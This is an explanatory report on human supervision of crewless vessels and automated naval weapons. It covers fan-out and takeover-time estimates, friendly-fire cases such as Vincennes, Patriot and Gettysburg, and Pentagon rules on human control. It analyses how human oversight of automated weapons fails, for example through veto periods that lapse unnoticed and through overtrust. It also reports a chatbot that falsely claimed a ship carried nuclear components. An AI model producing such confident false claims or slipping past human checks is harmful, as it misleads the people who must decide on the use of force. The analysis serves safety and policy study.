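Commercial shipping is making this change slowly. The Norwegian company Massterly won approval for an operator on shore to run one vessel in July 2025 and two vessels that October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three vessels, in which the operator still worked with bridge crews aboard, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

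### What a supervisor needs to know

A supervisor needs to know what the vessel has detected, what it is about to do, why, and how much time is left to stop it. A good report might read: "Radar and camera show a fishing boat ahead. This vessel is turning 30 degrees to starboard and will pass half a mile behind it. A port turn would cross its bow. You have three minutes to change this."

Madsen (2024), who works on collision-avoidance displays at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, ranks the system's projection of what will happen next as the most important information. Displays often emphasise what the vessel's sensors detect instead.

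The time remaining should count down to the last moment when stepping in still works, which comes well before the collision. If two vessels will collide in six minutes and the supervised one needs two minutes to turn clear, the supervisor has four minutes to step in. If understanding the situation takes three of those minutes, one is left.

### The fan-out estimate

The usual estimate of how many vessels one person can handle is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it in 2003. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vessel can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to put it right. Then

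fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each vessel can be left for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 10/2 + 1 = 6 vessels. The supervisor spends 2 minutes on each of the other five and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

Researchers still size drone fleets this way. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed the operator's attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which lasted five seconds, and the rest lasted roughly 38 to 51 seconds. At those rates, one person could supervise about 9 to 12 drones.

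*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that one person can supervise still more robots by giving a single order to a whole group, because the interaction time is divided among them. If a two-minute order covers four boats, the supervisor spends 30 seconds per boat. But if the software misinterprets the order, all four boats go to the wrong place.

### When several vessels need help at once

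The supervisor of six vessels in the example above is busy 100% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies have found that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of vessels to four.

The formula also assumes that only one vessel needs attention at a time. If four vessels each need attention at random times, for a sixth of the time overall, two or more will need it at once about 13% of the time. Queues make this worse, because a vessel that is waiting still needs attention when the next one does.

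A shared outage is harder still to handle, because the vessels all need attention at once. Suppose six vessels lose their satellite link, and each needs two minutes of one person's attention when the link returns. The last vessel waits ten minutes and, at 12 knots, travels two nautical miles while it waits. At the same rate, if one person had been supervising all two dozen boats that lost Starlink off California, the last would have waited 46 minutes.

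A low average workload does not prevent this. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would take up 9 to 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. In the busiest task, each robot needs 42 seconds of help, so if all ten called at the same time, the last would wait more than six minutes. The robots can pause while they wait, but a boat in a shipping lane may not be able to do so safely.

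Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each vessel in the example waits an average of three minutes before the supervisor attends to it, fan-out falls from six to three.

An experiment with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, measured how long drones wait for their operator. Each person supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences, and had to change the drones' plans when targets or threats changed. On average, operators took 82 seconds to deal with a drone, and drones waited 35 seconds in queues. The longest delay, 264 seconds, occurred when a drone needed attention and the operator had not noticed. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

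More help from the display did not always improve supervision. One version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the times measured in seconds would not apply to a naval control room.

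### Too much trust, and too little

A supervisor can overlook a problem when overworked, but also when nothing has happened for hours. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* warns that passive monitoring can leave operators "out of the loop", so that they misjudge what the automation can do and miss a brief chance to retake control.

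Trust affects how many vessels one person can supervise. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can operate unattended from how long its operator believes it can. They found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and that this number falls as the operator's belief becomes less accurate.

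In the example, a supervisor who trusts the vessels too little might check each one every four minutes, although it could run for ten. At two minutes a check, that supervisor can handle only three vessels, so a fleet would need more supervisors than necessary. Another supervisor might trust the vessels for 20 minutes. The simple formula then gives 11 vessels, which looks efficient, but each would spend ten minutes of every 22 in trouble with nobody attending to it.

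Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked seafarers how far they would trust an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or watch officers, and the rest were students and others. They looked at chart and ship-tracking images of a simple situation and a crowded one, and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and a display of how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

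The respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but they were neutral on whether it deserved trust. Their trust was about the same in both situations and did not clearly vary with age or experience at sea. Most did not change their decision after seeing the assistant's. In their written answers, they worried about faulty sensors, jamming and false satellite positions. They also worried that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, and one wrote that the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself".

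The study measures attitudes better than behaviour. The assistant was a set of prepared images and always gave the correct answer, so the survey could not show whether people would catch a mistake. Most respondents had already judged the situations correctly, which may be why they saw no reason to change their minds. Because the images were still, respondents were also under no time pressure. The people who dropped out may have held different views from those who finished.

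### Does it help to explain a manoeuvre?

A supervisor who knows why the software chose a turn should find it easier to trust good turns and reject bad ones. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with one the supervisor might have expected instead.

The planner uses model predictive control, so it gives each possible manoeuvre penalty points and picks the one with the lowest total. Suppose a large turn to starboard gets 10 points for collision risk and 8 for leaving the course, while a small turn gets 30 and 3. The planner picks the large turn, which totals 18 points against 33, mainly because its collision risk is lower. The display therefore compares how far from the other ship each turn would pass, since metres are easier for a navigator to understand than points.

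Four experienced deck officers each watched videos of four simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. The display showed the proposed path, the original route, one alternative and the reasons. The officers could pause and rewind before they accepted or declined the proposal.

All four officers accepted the proposals in the simple encounters. When two vessels approached head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs. In the last encounter, one declined. The officers found the explanations useful overall, especially the comparison with an alternative, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The display lacked the camera view and the full chart and radar tools that a navigator would expect.

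The explanations also gave the officers more to process. One officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough, while another thought explanations could speed up reactions among several ships. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand, which makes sense for someone supervising several vessels. If reading them made each interaction take three minutes instead of two, the fan-out in the example would fall from six to about four.

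The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it cannot establish that explanations improve decisions. The simulated system also had every vessel's exact position. On a real ship, an explanation based on a false track would be as fluent as one based on a true track. The method also selects only a reason that favours the software's choice, which could push people towards accepting it. In the example above, the supervisor would not learn that the small turn would have kept the vessel closer to its course.

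The participants in both studies were civilian navigators or students, not naval crews in combat. Naval crews train for emergencies together, so they might take over faster. But an enemy can jam links, create false contacts and attack several vessels at once. Tired or frightened people may judge these situations less well than someone watching a video they can pause.

### The time it takes to take over

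To take control of a vessel safely, a supervisor first has to work out where it is, what surrounds it and what it was set to do. Christensen and colleagues report that early tests with automated inland vessels suggest this takes more than 20 seconds, even in simple scenarios.

The nearest equivalent on a crewed merchant ship is the watch officer calling the captain to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). The mariners estimated that in an emergency they needed about three minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, though some answers ran up to ten. In their most stressful calls, they had about eight minutes to avert the danger.

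These are recollections rather than measurements, and an operator already at a console does not have to walk to the bridge. But a captain who gets there has an officer to explain the situation, while the supervisor of a crewless vessel has only the alarms and the display. In the 37 most stressful cases that the captains rated, the officer's handover was ineffective once and the bridge alarms were ineffective 11 times.

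*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator study of takeovers, in which 16 licensed navigators and 16 video gamers supervised small passenger ferries in a Norwegian canal. A ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which put it in the path of a second boat, and the supervisor had either 20 or 60 seconds to take control. The time available affected performance most, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the system gave a warning.

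*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports on the wider experiment. People did worse with three ferries than with one, but the three-ferry condition also had heavier traffic, which may explain part of the difference. Watching passively for half an hour rather than five minutes had only minor effects, which is mildly reassuring, but a watch at sea usually lasts for hours. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

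### Is there time to decide?

Human supervision, which supporters of crewless vessels often cite in answer to worries about control, works only if the supervisor has enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. The table compares the time available with two takeover times, an optimistic 20 seconds and the captains' three minutes. The first danger is the crossing ship from the worked example in the section on collision avoidance. The missiles fly 5 metres above the water towards a boat whose radar is 3 metres up, so they come into view about 16 km away, by the horizon formula in the section on radio links.

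| Danger | Time until impact | Left after 20 seconds | Left after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing ship, 5 nautical miles away | 15.6 minutes | 15.3 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| Small boat first detected at half a mile, closing at 20 knots | 90 seconds | 70 seconds | Too late |
| Missile at 300 metres per second | 54 seconds | 34 seconds | Too late |
| Missile at 900 metres per second | 18 seconds | Too late | Too late |

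The remaining time must also cover the turn or the defensive shot. For the crossing ship, there is plenty of time if the supervisor is free. But if this vessel is last in a queue of six, the ten-minute wait cuts the available time from 12.6 minutes to 2.6, and a large ship may need most of that to turn clear.

No supervisor can assess a threat from scratch in 18 seconds, but people can decide beforehand whether a defensive weapon may fire by itself, and at what. When the vessel is attacking, it can usually hold fire until someone answers, though the target may escape.

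Giving the supervisor a veto does not solve the problem. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Suppose a supervisor is busy two-thirds of the time with two-minute tasks and finishes each task before looking at the next alert. About half of all 30-second veto periods would run out before the supervisor looked at the alert, and the weapon would fire. If the log recorded only that there was no veto, nobody could tell from it whether the supervisor had agreed or had been looking at another vessel.

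A safe default behaviour, such as stopping, gives a vessel's supervisor more time to deal with slower emergencies like an encounter with a fishing boat, but it doesn't help against a missile. MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, concluded in a study of inland shipping that without a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position, a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse.

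## AI in the chain from detection to firing

For more than forty years, warship crews have had to decide in advance when a defensive weapon may fire by itself. Investigators have reconstructed several of their accidents almost minute by minute, and these reconstructions are useful evidence of how people work with automated weapons.

On a warship, sailors run the combat system from consoles in the combat information centre. They and the software take each contact through eight steps:

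| Step | What rule-based automation does | What machine learning can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reports any echo that stands out from the background by a set amount | Separates small drones from birds and waves |
| Form a track | Joins successive echoes with a Kalman filter | Matches echoes to tracks better in a crowded sky |
| Identify | Checks speed, height, air routes and radio replies against fixed rules | Combines the clues into a probability and flags unusual behaviour |
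| Rank threats | Sorts tracks by time to impact and predicted miss distance | Estimates intent from patterns of movement |
| Assign a weapon | Works out which weapons can reach the target in time | Finds good pairings faster in a mass attack, though ordinary optimisation does much of this |
| Authorise | Waits for a person, or applies a rule that the captain has approved | Summarises the evidence for and against the shot |
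| Fire | Launches and guides the missile | Helps the missile's seeker to recognise its target |
| Assess | Checks whether the target is still flying | Distinguishes a damaged missile from falling debris |

Identification errors do the most harm, because the later steps can work perfectly against the wrong target. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since airliners cannot answer the military signal and transponders break.

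Machine learning could help distinguish attacks from harmless flights by combining many weak clues. But a ship records thousands of harmless ones for every real attack, so engineers have to train the software largely on simulated attacks, and a real enemy may behave differently.

The last step, checking whether a shot hit, also saves ammunition. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. Firing two at once destroys the target 91% of the time. Firing one, then a second only if the first misses, gives the same 91% but uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of two. This works only if the ship has enough time to check the result before firing again.

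### Why navies let weapons fire by themselves

A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.5 km away, by the horizon formula in the section on radio links. If the crew aims to hit the missile 10 km from the ship, an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second needs 11 seconds to get there. That leaves the crew and the combat system about 47 seconds for everything before launch if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, and about 8 seconds if it flies at 900.

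Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets the captain choose how much of this work to automate. In manual mode, operators carry out the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the shot and a person fires, which keeps a human in the loop. Auto-Special, the most automatic mode, puts a human on the loop. The system fires at any track that meets conditions the crew has set, such as speed, height and direction, unless somebody stops it. A separate switch blocks all missile launches.

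Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. It is effective to about 1.5 km, a distance that a missile at 300 metres per second crosses in 5 seconds. In automatic mode it searches, picks a target, fires, tracks its own bullets to correct its aim, and stops when the target is gone. In manual mode it searches and picks a target, then recommends firing and waits for an operator. Phalanx classifies objects by their movement alone, without IFF, which is tolerable because few friendly objects fly low and fast straight at a warship.

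Ships have been hit both when a Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode and when it was. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not put the ship's Phalanx in automatic mode. In 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of reflective material that decoy missiles. The gun fired at the chaff and hit Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

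### Why most alarms can be false

At ranges beyond a few kilometres, harmless contacts greatly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose a ship tracks 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are hostile, and its classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds. On average, it would flag 4.95 of the hostile contacts and 9.95 of the 995 harmless ones as hostile. Only a third of the flagged contacts would be hostile, so a ship that fired at all of them would shoot at twice as many harmless contacts as hostile ones. If the classifier were right 99.9% of the time, 83% of the flagged contacts would be hostile.

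A second check helps a great deal, provided it works. Suppose the 995 harmless contacts are all friendly aircraft with transponders, no enemy can answer the IFF question, and the ship questions every contact that sets off the alarm. The crew then considers firing only at those that stay silent:

| Friendly aircraft whose IFF reply gets through | Silent and hostile | Silent but friendly | Share of silent contacts that are hostile |
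|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.95 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 50% | 4.95 | 4.98 | 50% |
| None, because the ship's IFF has failed | 4.95 | 9.95 | 33% |

A captain who does not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system has failed will estimate a 91% chance that a silent contact is hostile, when the real chance is 33%. The crew needs to know that the IFF has failed, since a better classifier would not correct the captain's estimate.

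Real wars can have worse ratios. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot units shot down two of those aircraft. That is one flight in about 20,000, yet it is also 2 of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. (Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.)

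### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The cruiser's crew shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the ship's data tapes recorded a steady climb and a continuous civilian transponder code, and that data from a second warship, USS Sides, matched. The official inquiry also found that the airliner was transmitting on the civilian channel, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

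The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the Vincennes' crew concluded the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter, although it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. They took it for an F-14, and it did not answer their radio warnings. The captain fired two missiles when the aircraft was nine miles away.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was not joining the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In effect, the captain presumed the airliner was hostile unless he had evidence that it was harmless. After the attack on the Stark in the same waters a year earlier, a captain had good reason to fear waiting too long.

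The Navy had developed Aegis to protect carriers from massed air attack, then sent it to a narrow strait under an airline route. During a gun battle, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci denied that the crew had been negligent but announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The inquiry had faulted one officer for passing unverified information to the captain. Nobody was ultimately disciplined, and the approval memo in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered that an administrative censure be withdrawn.

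### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Aegis gave the Vincennes crew correct data. In 2003 Patriot gave its crews wrong answers, and they trusted them.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew checked for an IFF reply and got none. They had about one minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

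The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), traced the classification to the software's criteria, which were broad enough to fit a landing jet because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. IFF also failed, because the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

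The battery was also short of information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby and left the engagement software in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radio interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft,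 killing the pilot.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the shot in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, thought that was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene.

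The Army had known about part of the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix this, and the findings did not reach operator training. In a 2003 briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

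Hawley's account vindicates his own 1992 warning about the automatic mode, but the Defense Science Board largely agreed with him. The Board blamed IFF that had performed badly in many exercises, poor data-sharing between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic operating procedure that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

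### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had just attacked the carrier group with drones and cruise missiles. Gettysburg then fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A minute later, the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

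The combat system had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, as had Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shots. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives these details from the Navy's investigation.

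The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they took the jets for cruise missiles. They treated the lack of an IFF reply as strong evidence that the jets were not friendly, although with IFF not working it was almost no evidence (the bottom row of the IFF table above).

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

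People elsewhere had better information. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Problems had been neglected for months before that night. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group whose air defence it directed. The air-defence plan for that evening's operations had not reached every unit. Task & Purpose reports that the group had fewer chances to train before deployment than expected, which made it harder for the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft to work together. The IFF software fault also affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

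The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to weak training, cohesion and backup. It leaves out the equipment, which makes it an incomplete account of what the investigation found. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had already blamed the software. Citing unnamed sources, he wrote that identification messages got stuck in the Aegis software and that the Navy had not told the ship about the fault. The Navy later admitted a fleet-wide IFF problem, which supports part of his account, but the rest is unconfirmed.

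### What AI does on crewed ships now

The automation in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written. There is little public evidence of machine learning in the same role at sea. In 2021 the Royal Navy tried two AI programs aboard HMS Lancaster and HMS Dragon during a live missile exercise. One monitored the air picture and raised alerts, while the other identified incoming missiles and recommended a weapon. This experiment fell far short of fleet-wide deployment.

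American plans go further, to language-model agents that would read tracks and messages, query other software about fuel or weapon ranges, and draft options for a commander. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, which brings AI agents into planning at military headquarters. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. These announcements establish what the Pentagon wants, but not that a language model has a place in any warship's firing chain.

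Language models may also be too slow for missile defence. Those that chose paths for the research boat described in the section on collision avoidance took about 30 seconds to respond, which is most of the 47 seconds in the example above and nearly four times the 8 seconds available against the faster missile. Newer models on a ship's own computers could be quicker, but language models are better suited to slower work. On Gettysburg, for example, an agent might have checked hours earlier whether every unit had received the air-defence plan.

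AI used for slower work, such as analysis, can also lead to the use of force. In September 2026 the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) cited a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, that a chatbot used by an analyst, not part of a ship's combat system, had wrongly claimed a Chinese ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. American troops had already prepared to board the ship when officials found the mistake and called off the operation. The US military did not initially comment. If the account is right, people caught the error because a boarding takes time to prepare, whereas a missile crew would have had a minute or less.

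### Would AI have held fire?

The case for AI is that every one of these aircraft gave some sign that it was harmless, and that software does not panic or lose track of a contact during a gunfight:

| Aircraft | What better software might have done | What could still have defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Shown the climb, the civilian code and the air route next to the proposed target | Officers too stressed to look |
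| Tornado | Pointed out that the track also fitted an aircraft landing at the base nearby | The faulty transponder and missing data links |
| F/A-18 in 2003 | Asked for confirmation from another radar before firing | Poor data-sharing between systems |
| F/A-18s in 2024 | Kept their friendly labels from take-off to landing, and warned that IFF was failing | Gaps in radar coverage and in Link 16 |

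Much of this needs no machine learning. A program could find a broken IFF by counting replies. If ten friendly aircraft are in range and each normally answers 95% of the time, the chance that none answers is about one in ten trillion. An intermittent fault like Gettysburg's is harder to spot, but a falling reply rate would still show up within minutes.

The argument against adding AI is that, if fed by a broken IFF, a missing data link or a false radar track, it would reach the same wrong answer sooner, and its confident output might make it harder for a junior sailor to object. It also would not have given Gettysburg more days with her strike group. Patriot gives this argument some historical support. Hawley notes that its developers had already pursued more artificial intelligence to fix misclassified tracks, but the software and crew together remained unreliable. He also concludes that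 an automated system with a badly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require.

The accidents are stronger evidence for software that checks for reasons not to fire than for software that speeds up the shot. A person decided to fire at the airliner, the Tornado and the jets in the Red Sea, so human approval alone was not enough to prevent these mistakes. A faster decision would not have saved anyone in these cases, and a slower one would probably have saved the Tornado. But accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out the attacks that quick automatic fire stopped, and the nine ballistic missiles Patriot stopped are evidence for firing quickly. None of the accidents involved a modern learned classifier either, so they are better evidence of the effects of bad data and poor training than of how often such a classifier would be wrong.

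AI's speed would help most in stopping a mistaken attack. About a minute separated the two missiles in the Red Sea, and the strike group already had signs that the first target was friendly. Software could have sent those signs to the cruiser at once and blocked further shots at similar tracks until an officer cleared them. The block would need a time limit and an override, because the ship might have less than a minute to fire if the next track were a cruise missile.

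## Rules on human control and on the legal status of crewless warships

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every shot before a weapon fires, although many people believe it does. Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" appears neither in the version CSIS described nor in the 2023 text, which is still the latest public version.

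Officials have encouraged the belief. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was making a claim about current practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, and autonomous if it can select them itself. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still autonomous, and the directive's term for it is "operator-supervised". Its design must let the operator stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

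Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts several kinds and leaves some equipment out altogether. For ships and boats, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Example | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Seahawk as delivered, with a sonar and no guns | Outside the directive | No |
| An explosive boat that a pilot steers by hand into its target | Probably outside, as a manually guided munition | No |
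| A sea mine | Outside the directive | No |
| A missile that homes in on a ship an officer picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Autonomous | No, exempt |
| The same gun on a crewless ship | Autonomous | No, exempt since 2023 |
| A crewless boat that hunts any missile boat of one class | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The exemption for crewless vessels is wider than the one for crewed ships, which covers only weapons meant to stop attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, but the Pentagon's dictionary counts ships and aircraft as materiel, so the targets need not be missiles or drones. A supervised gun that automatically selected and fired at a slow, crewed boat approaching a crewless ship might therefore be exempt from the senior review, though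 it would still need testing and a legal review.

The directive also defines supervision by the weapon's design and does not limit how many weapons one person may watch. A gun can therefore count as supervised even if its operator is busy with five other vessels.

Weapons without an exemption need two approvals. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition decides in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within its commander's limits on time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, tests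 must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Formal development begins only after an early design phase, so a company can build and try out a prototype before any of these officials has approved it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A navy that retrains its recognition software every month has to decide each time whether the difference is substantial, and the directive sets no threshold.

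The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver, report any change to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, submit a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

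Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

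Appropriate judgement might mean that a captain decided the day before which tracks the gun may fire at, if a missile is 18 seconds away, or that somebody looks at a picture before the weapon fires, if the target is a fishing boat four miles off. One fixed rule would handle at least one of these cases badly, so the flexibility is sensible. But an outsider cannot check whether a weapon complies, because the standard sets no minimum for decision time or for evidence about the target.

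The definition of a "specific target group" has a similar gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

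The problem is worse at sea. If a flotilla scatters at 30 knots, after 20 minutes each boat can be anywhere within ten nautical miles of where it started, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. A drone that finds a missile boat in that area has to identify whether it is one the officer selected. If the drone picks a different boat that looks similar, it has in effect chosen its own target while still counting as semi-autonomous.

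It is uncertain whether the United States already has offensive weapons designed to work this way. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed developing any. Just Security found no reports that the US military has fielded one, but it says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually qualify.

### What changed in 2026

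The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of war and the progress of rivals may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces hit and for obeying the law of war.

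Officers train and write requirements with doctrine in mind, so a doctrine chapter about the future is good evidence of the direction the Pentagon wants to take, though it does not authorise anyone to field a weapon.

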